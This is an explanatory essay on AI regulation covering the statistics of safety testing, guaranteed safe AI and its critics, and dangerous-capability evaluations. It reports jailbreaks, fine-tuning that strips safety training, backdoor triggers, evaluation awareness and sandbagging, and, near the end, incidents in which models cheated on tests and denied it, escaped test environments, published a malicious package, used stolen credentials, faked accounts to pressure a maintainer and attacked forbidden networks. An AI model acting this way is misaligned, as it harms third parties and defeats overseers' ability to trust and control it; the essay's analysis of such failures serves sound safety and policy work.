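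The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, made a similar case in September 2026. Asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction, he said countries had to "harden and build" their defences, because "testing is good but clearly insufficient". But he also said that governments need the best testing in the world to understand the risks, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

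Unlike rules on uses or developers, good defences still work after someone publishes a model's weights. Their main weakness is the time they take to build. Anthropic warns that the most important ones take years and that nobody can assemble them in a crisis. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances fast enough to create several new dangers within a few years.

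Judgements about how much a model adds to existing dangers can also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that publishing a model's weights added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented cyberattack abilities. It criticises the resulting restrictions on access, arguing that they concentrate power in a few companies and distract from hardening infrastructure.

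The argument from context is weakest for capabilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attacker needs more than information. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, some of which governments can control. Such controls lower the risk, but a pathogen spreads and evolves after its release, so one failure at one DNA supplier could be enough. Defences against a model that escapes its developer's control are even less developed. Anthropic calls that agenda less mature, and Toner says her argument does not cover this case.

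Governments have also been slow to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor blame this on the number of agencies, legislatures and private operators that have to act together. An order restricting a few AI companies is much easier to issue, and the companies bear the cost.

### What the other camps have accepted

Supporters of certification and thresholds already accept much of the argument about context. Safety cases and the approvals Brinsa proposes apply only to a stated setting. Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a dangerous capability depends on how much risk a model adds, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

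California has also written the idea of regulating companies into law, through a revenue test in SB 53 that accompanies its compute threshold. Anthropic's framework would likewise combine training computation with a company's revenue or research spending.

Developers have endorsed stronger defences most openly. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter calling for a "global surge" in defensive work. Signing such a letter takes little effort and does not commit a company to delay a model until the defences are ready.

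The critics have also moved closer to the other camps. Toner favours trials that measure how much models help people make weapons, and sees value in the months or years it takes for open models to match the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that voluntary evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with Anthropic about what should happen when an evaluation goes badly. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such a ban would work only if a government extended it to open weights, access through companies' servers, and eventually the research that scientists may publish.

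## Can a general-purpose model be shown to be safe?

Approval regulation makes sense only if a developer can show that its model is safe. If nobody can, requiring approval amounts to a ban, or officials will accept weaker evidence and call it proof of safety. A developer could test the model a very large number of times, or try to prove mathematically that it cannot misbehave. Engineers have tried both for decades with the software that flies airliners and shuts down nuclear reactors, and their experience is a good guide to the limits of each method.

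### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model passes n independent tests that are representative of real use. The formula for a drug trial that finds no side effects also applies here, so testers can be 95% confident only that the model's failure rate, p, is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

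Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths.

Suppose a regulator wants the same confidence that a model fails less than once in ten million uses. The developer needs 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million tests, and the model must pass all of them. If it fails one, the developer needs about 47 million in total. A model that only just meets this limit would still fail 100 times a day if people used it a billion times a day. Reducing that to one failure a day would require a limit of one in a billion, which takes three billion tests without a failure. Whether 100 failures a day is tolerable depends on what they are, since society can live with 100 rude answers but not with 100 working recipes for a pathogen.

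Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about ten billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

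Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

so the observer should give even odds that it will last another t hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to watch for a billion hours first, or about 114,000 years.

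Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve this problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a million computers ran such a system, each of those faults would appear about 200 times a year.

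AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because their tests are quick. A service that answers a billion requests a day could get through 30 million in about 43 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible. The main doubts were now about the test equipment and whatever judges the answers.

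Judging the answers is the harder part with a general-purpose model. A specialist who spent one minute on each of 30 million answers would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster but will miss some failures. If it catches a fraction s of them, a clean record supports only the weaker bound p ≈ 3/(s × n), so a grader that catches half the failures doubles the number of tests required. Medical reviewers have the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a treatment reported as harmless to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

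The tests also have to be independent. A developer can produce 30 million prompts by rewording an original 1,000, but if the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the developer learns little more than it would from testing the original 1,000.

### Users who look for failures

Even an enormous number of tests provides no evidence about uses that the tests do not represent. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. They infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, though the rule of three supports only an upper limit of three failures per million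 miles at 95% confidence. They add that the inference may stop holding if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars.

Attackers deliberately search for the rare prompts that make a model fail. Suppose that one prompt in ten million gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Testers who sample prompts at random will probably never find one. An attacker starts from a prompt that almost works, changes it after each refusal, and posts the successful version online. The model that passed the tests may then fail almost every time someone copies that prompt. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, and users got around its protections within a day of its release. They also point out that a saboteur could train a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, which can be as hard to find as a code is to break.

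Testers can imitate attackers, and a red team's failure to break a model is evidence about how much effort an attack would take. If 20 specialists spend 100 hours each without success, an attacker with similar skill and time will probably fail too. But this result doesn't provide a failure rate, and it is weak evidence about whether thousands of people who share their discoveries for a year would fail. Tests are also unrepresentative if the model can tell them from real use, even when no attacker is involved.

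Developers often respond by adding layers of protection. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will miss only one attack in a million. But Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence, citing an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. If half the attacks that beat the first filter also beat the second, the two together miss one attack in 2,000. The second filter still helps, but it only halves the number of successful attacks, whereas it would cut them a thousandfold if the filters failed independently.

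### Four claims that people call "safe"

A company that calls its model safe may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testers saw no failure | A record of what they tried and how they checked the answers | They looked in the wrong places or overlooked failures |
| The model passed the test | A test and a pass mark that someone fixed in advance, and a result that others can repeat | The test leaves out the danger, or the model does worse outside it |
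| Failures will be rare in use | A large random sample of real use, reliable checking, and monitoring after release | The users, the attackers or the model change |
| Failure is impossible | A proof that covers every permitted input, and evidence that its assumptions hold in the real world | An assumption is false |

Most published results support one of the first two claims. A certificate like the one Hassabis proposes would support the second, but the public might reasonably take it to mean that failures will be rare, which is a claim about millions of people who had no part in the tests.

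Good engineering practice is not enough to show that a model is safe. A developer may report that it filtered its training data, reviewed its code and hired outside experts. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that such practices make software more likely to be free of faults, but do not show how often it will fail if it has some. They were astonished that engineers who used a major industrial safety standard still could not agree on what failure rate anyone could claim for a system built the way it recommends.

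### When the system changes after the tests

Test results apply only to the version of a model that the testers had. Developers and customers routinely *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights and can undo earlier safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its protections, though less.

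A developer's repairs raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time without a failure. The developer could carry over some confidence from the old version by showing that the two are similar enough, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software. A strict regulator would therefore restart the count of clean tests after every update, while a lenient one would rely on a smaller set of repeat tests, which might not include whatever the update had broken.

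New tools and permissions can change a model's risk even if its weights stay the same, as they did for the email assistant that could send its own replies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone can turn a model that only gives advice into an agent with a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out.

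Longer tasks raise the risk too. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000, so a test of single steps would show a success rate of 99.9%. In a task with 500 steps, if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

### What guaranteed safe AI would prove

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests cannot establish safety for highly capable systems, and propose replacing or supplementing tests with mathematics. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They compare AI today with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

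Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In symbols, for every action a that the verifier lets through,

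P(a breaks the specification, according to the world model) ≤ δ

where δ is a limit that society has chosen.

A machine that synthesises DNA to order is a good example because its specification can be simple, such as never producing any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The world model would describe how the machine's electronics and chemistry turn an order into a molecule. The verifier would prove that no order, however disguised, results in a listed sequence. An AI system could design the orders, and nobody would need to understand how that system works, because the proof would concern the machine that carries them out.

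Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much assurance they would give. On the scale for verifiers, improvised tests rank lowest, followed by standard tests and automated attacks. Only the top three of the eleven levels provide the strong guarantees they want. The lowest of those three consists of methods that can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

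They also address some obvious difficulties. People are too complex to predict, so the world model could list everything a person might do, and the proof would have to hold in every case. The world model may also be wrong, so engineers should estimate the chance of an error. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one chance in a million of an error at each step, the guarantee is 99% reliable over 10,000 steps but only 37% reliable over a million. They therefore suggest approving systems for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model has failed, and keeping a simpler backup system ready.

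They concede that specifications become much harder to write for general-purpose systems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and then model all the possible consequences of the advice. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may work until a capable system finds harmful actions that the list does not cover.

### The critics' objections

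Critics focus on the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal methods to prove that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. The proofs did not cover the landing itself, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian surroundings. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, in which case even perfect proofs about the code would leave the other 80%.

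Biology is harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson notes that a leading whole-cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Predicting exactly what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person might require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving the products of DNA machines harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also thinks that even a small language model has far too many weights for existing verification tools, and that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem, because a developer would still have to convince everyone that the world model is accurate.

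A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposal was narrower, since proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. That is right about the DNA machine described above. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would check whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system. The narrow proof is still worth having because it would stop people from ordering smallpox from the DNA machine, though it would not stop them from ordering a new virus that is not on any list.

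Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that a regulator can dispute them. This is a good argument for writing world models, but it does not make them accurate. One of the group later published *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and a critic there asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. The critic also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems were limited to tasks that people can formally verify.

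Even a correct proof may not describe the machine in use. An inspector would have to check that the circuits match the design and that nobody has tampered with them. Chatbot users cannot tell whether the system they are connected to is the one in the proof, so Dickson expects such proofs to need continual physical inspection.

Researchers are still working on better world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and, as they learn, build a symbolic version of it for formal analysis. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error between the two. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys the field and warns that accurate predictions do not make a system safe, because an error in what the system observes, remembers or does can still lead to a dangerous decision and may persist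 when the system updates itself.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, a strong objection to guaranteed safe AI was that scarce specialists needed a long time to prove even simple properties of software. That objection is now much weaker. In Taylor (2026), *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, the head of Axiomatic AI describes how an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and supplied proofs that anyone can download and check by computer in minutes. People can rely on such a proof without understanding it or trusting the model that wrote it, as long as they trust the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

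The software around AI models may benefit soonest. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems rewrite old code with a proof that the new version does the same job and lacks certain security flaws. This is realistic when proofs take little work to produce, whether for login systems, the controls on a DNA synthesiser, or the program that restricts which commands an AI agent may run. A regulator could then require a proof for such components while accepting weaker evidence about the model itself.

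But a better prover cannot prove a false claim. If some prompt leads a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, then no proof exists that it never will, and an ideal prover could at most find the prompt. Users have repeatedly found ways round the protections of general-purpose models, so the strongest safety claims are false for many of these models.

Unlike a mathematical problem, the claim "this model will not help a terrorist" also doesn't specify exactly what must be proved. Taylor says that engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind mathematics in checking AI output. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and specifications, but he based this on the AI of 2024, and AI has progressed enough since then that his timetable may not hold. AI systems can already help with specifications by suggesting cases in which two versions of a rule would give different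 results, though people would still have to decide which result they want.

### What the theorems rule out

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that it is logically impossible to prove advanced AI safe. The argument uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Any harmless program can be extended so that it does something harmful after it finishes. The extended program does harm only if the original stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program would do harm would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. A sufficiently general AI system could run any program, so the paper concludes that no checker could always tell whether such a system was safe.

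The theorem assumes a checker that gives a correct answer about every possible program, including programs with unlimited time and memory. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, replies that engineers can still verify particular programs, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. A regulator can also avoid needing an answer in every case by rejecting any system that lacks a proof. This policy would reject some harmless systems, but it is still logically possible.

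If a language model's prompts and answers are limited in length, there are finitely many of them, so in principle someone could check every case. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The practical obstacle for such a model is therefore the number of cases rather than Turing's theorem.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The proofs resemble Turing's. In a simplified version, a program asks the system whether the program will stop, then does the opposite of what the system predicts. If the system declines to answer, the program stops.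 Either prediction would be false, so a safe system has to decline. A person who trusts the system can work this out and so knows that the program will stop. The system cannot give that answer, so it fails to match human ability.

This rules out less than the title suggests. Regulators care about harm, which a system can cause without making a false claim, for instance by giving accurate instructions for building a weapon. A system that declines to answer a few specially constructed puzzles would also be good enough for almost any purpose. The paper acknowledges that practical uses may rest on looser definitions of safety and trust. Neither theorem prevents a regulator from certifying a particular system for a particular use.

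### What regulators certify in other fields

The best reply to these difficulties is that no regulator has ever required proof that a product is safe. Drug and aircraft regulators accept a level of risk for a stated use, and they have done so even where the evidence fell short of their own numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's guidance on software, in which the industry admitted that no available method could estimate the chance of remaining errors with enough confidence, and so set no numerical limit and recommended good practice and documentation. They objected that the industry required a very low failure rate, could not show that it had achieved one, and certified the software by other, insufficient means.

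They preferred the approach of British nuclear regulators, whose guidelines barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems, so nobody had to make an unprovable claim about the software. Their 2011 article suggests that society could also accept less stringent limits for some systems, at least at first, if it treats this as an open political decision about acceptable risk.

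The comparison with other fields weakens the demand for absolute proof, but AI regulators would start with fewer grounds for confidence than regulators in those fields had. Engineers can build a bridge to carry much more than its expected load and know that it will hold lighter loads. Software has no such margin, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. Engineers also gain confidence by keeping designs simple and changing them gradually, but general-purpose models are extremely complex, and developers often replace them within months.

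An AI regulator could follow the nuclear example by narrowing the claim. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical assistant from the first section, wants approval for a group of hospitals whose staff would use it 10,000 times a day to summarise medical papers. The regulator decides to tolerate one seriously misleading summary in 100,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs 300,000 tests without such an error, which it can draw at random from requests in a pilot scheme. Staff have little reason to attack the system, so the sample is reasonably representative. At the tolerated rate, the hospitals would get one seriously misleading summary every ten days, and doctors who read the original papers would catch some of those.

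As in Brinsa's proposal, the approval would cover only one version of Alder with stated permissions, and any change would require new evidence. For the worst outcomes, the regulator could copy the nuclear rule and assume that Alder's own protections fail at least once in 10,000 attacks. It would then require barriers outside the model, such as checks on who has an account.

This is much less than a developer of a general-purpose model wants to sell. Each approval would cover a small part of what the model can do, and the regulator would have to decide whether to ban all other uses or leave them alone. For a chatbot that anyone can use, the regulator would also have to specify the attackers, for example by asking whether a red team of a certain size could break the protections within 2,000 hours.

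Gradual release could supply some of the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds that a model with a million failure-free uses will go another million without a failure, so a developer might double a model's total use at each stage. This is sensible when the possible failure is a misleading summary, which people can correct, but reckless when it is helping someone cause a pandemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

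## Can tests find dangerous capabilities in time?

A threshold approach works only if testers find a specified danger before the developer releases the model, or at the latest before it publishes the weights. In 2025, tests of whether models could help make biological weapons were often inconclusive, and two leading developers added safeguards without a clear result. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real companies during security tests, and that one of these attacks had happened about seven months earlier.

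### From a question set to a decision

Testers usually begin with the quickest and cheapest tests, such as automated question sets, and go on to harder ones if a model does well. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. OpenAI might reasonably have stopped testing there if o3 had done much worse than the experts. Because it did better, testers had to find out whether its knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory.

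Agent tasks take more work to set up. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common format in computer security, the model must break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A program can check the flag, so scoring needs no human judgement. Expert red-teamers can investigate anything suspicious, including dangers that no fixed test covers. Uplift trials come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they are slow and expensive.

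The developer then compares the results with its thresholds. If the results conflict, as when a model outscores specialists on questions but gives beginners little help, managers have to decide which result to give more weight.

### What a failed test leaves open

Success in a fair test proves that a model has a capability, but a model may fail only because of weak *elicitation*, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. This happened with GPT-4 Turbo on the security benchmark in the first section. Testers can improve elicitation by giving a model better software, switching off its misuse filters, or letting it try again.

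Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If its true success rate was 30%, a test with one attempt would miss the capability 70% of the time, while a test with ten attempts would miss it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). If the success rate were 5%, a test with ten attempts would still miss the capability about 60% of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

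Even a successful result can mislead testers if the model cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the flag in a file the testers forgot to hide has not shown that it can break into anything. Testers therefore need to check how the model succeeded, which takes much longer than checking the flag.

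### A trial with 60 people

Suppose that 30 people attempt a laboratory task with web search alone, and 30 others attempt it with web search and a model. If the model raises each person's chance of success from 10% to 25%, then on average three people will succeed in the first group and seven or eight in the second.

With groups this small, the difference between them varies a lot by chance, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Under the usual 5% test, a difference counts as significant only if it reaches about 19 points. The true difference is 15 points, so most such trials fall short. The chance of detecting it is roughly

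P(Z > (19.2 − 15) / 9.6) = P(Z > 0.44) ≈ 0.33

where Z follows the standard normal distribution and 9.6 points is the standard error at the true success rates. The trial therefore detects the difference only about a third of the time. To detect it four times in five, the testers would need about 100 people in each group. A regulator that took "no significant difference" to mean "no danger" would clear this model two times in three, even though it more than doubles a beginner's chance of success.

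Hong and colleagues (2026) reported a larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or one that had only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

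This is fairly strong evidence that the models did not greatly help novices complete the whole process. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. The trial provides weaker evidence about smaller gains on single steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

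The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time it appeared in February 2026.

### Decisions on inconclusive evidence

Developers could not wait for trials of this size. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. This gain of about 2.5 times was well below the fivefold gain that Anthropic had estimated would add significant risk. But the groups were small, and the quality of a written plan is a poor measure of whether someone could acquire a weapon.

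Anthropic applied the third safety level in its policy, ASL-3, to Opus 4 even though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. ASL-3 required stronger security and protections against weapons misuse. The company applied it because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines that level.

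Both companies were unsure and chose caution, which was sensible when a missed danger could kill many people. Caution was also practical because each had safeguards available and could still release its product.

Precaution also makes the tests less useful. If testers can never rule out a danger in the most capable models, all of those models get the safeguards regardless of their test scores.

### Tests that replaced the saturated ones

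A test is *saturated* when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. By 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it was also using CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find unreported software flaws.

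UK AISI has made its tests harder since 2023, moving from conversations with chatbots to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated attacks with many steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was significantly better at these longer attacks. No model had yet completed Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated networks. About a month later, a newer version of the model completed it and also finished the institute's other simulated network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. A regulator who had relied on the earlier result to assume that models could not complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong within about a month.

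Other new tests examine a model's propensities. In one UK AISI test, a model takes over a task after earlier reasoning and actions have started to sabotage safety research, and testers see whether it continues the sabotage. UK AISI considers such tests significantly harder to design than capability tests. A model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test.

### Models that recognise tests

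OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Models that detect a test may give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

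A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it seem either more or less dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, distinguishes between a model that notices its surroundings are simulated and one that realises the test is about its behaviour. If a model thinks an attack will hurt nobody, it may attack more readily than it would in reality, and the test will exaggerate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model holds back, as it may when it realises that testers want to see whether it behaves well.

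The institute read the models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which was correct, since another AI system was generating them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. These figures may miss runs in which a model recognised the test without writing so.

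Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading that activity examined transcripts from the company's automated audit. A judge then concluded that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot correct the audit's results for the model's awareness.

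One way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered one unusual task, and peralice called the results very tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate may partly reflect how obvious the test is.

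Researchers can also suppress the internal activity that represents a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Another explanation, according to Anthropic, is that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

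A model might also recognise a capability test and deliberately underperform. Testers can look for this by training the model further on the task or by checking whether its score is oddly low for a model of its general ability. As with any other failed search, finding nothing is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

### What Anthropic's tests missed in Mythos 5

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

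Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company whose setup instructions told staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No such package existed, so the model published a malicious one under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026.

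In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which a model acts as its developer intends. It said the models had mistaken the targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped attacking a company once it identified the company as real.

Anthropic changed its mind on 9 September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.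 The newest model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging, because that model continued its attack in most reruns.

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment of this severity was present. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had rated it roughly comparable to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while noting that it showed significant awareness of being tested. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real.

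Some of the evidence may have been available in time. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the exercises as pre-deployment testing, and the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July dated from April. Anthropic did not look for such behaviour in the transcripts until OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

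UK AISI ran into the same problem separately. Between 25 and 28 July, it recorded 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the attack on an open-source project that Brinsa described, the model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting its malicious code. The maintainer never did, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

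The test conditions contributed to what happened, because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that faulty instructions in some exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. Ordinary users would not have faced a model in these conditions, but the tests showed how it behaved when it could not finish a task by permitted means.

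### Two readings of the same improvement

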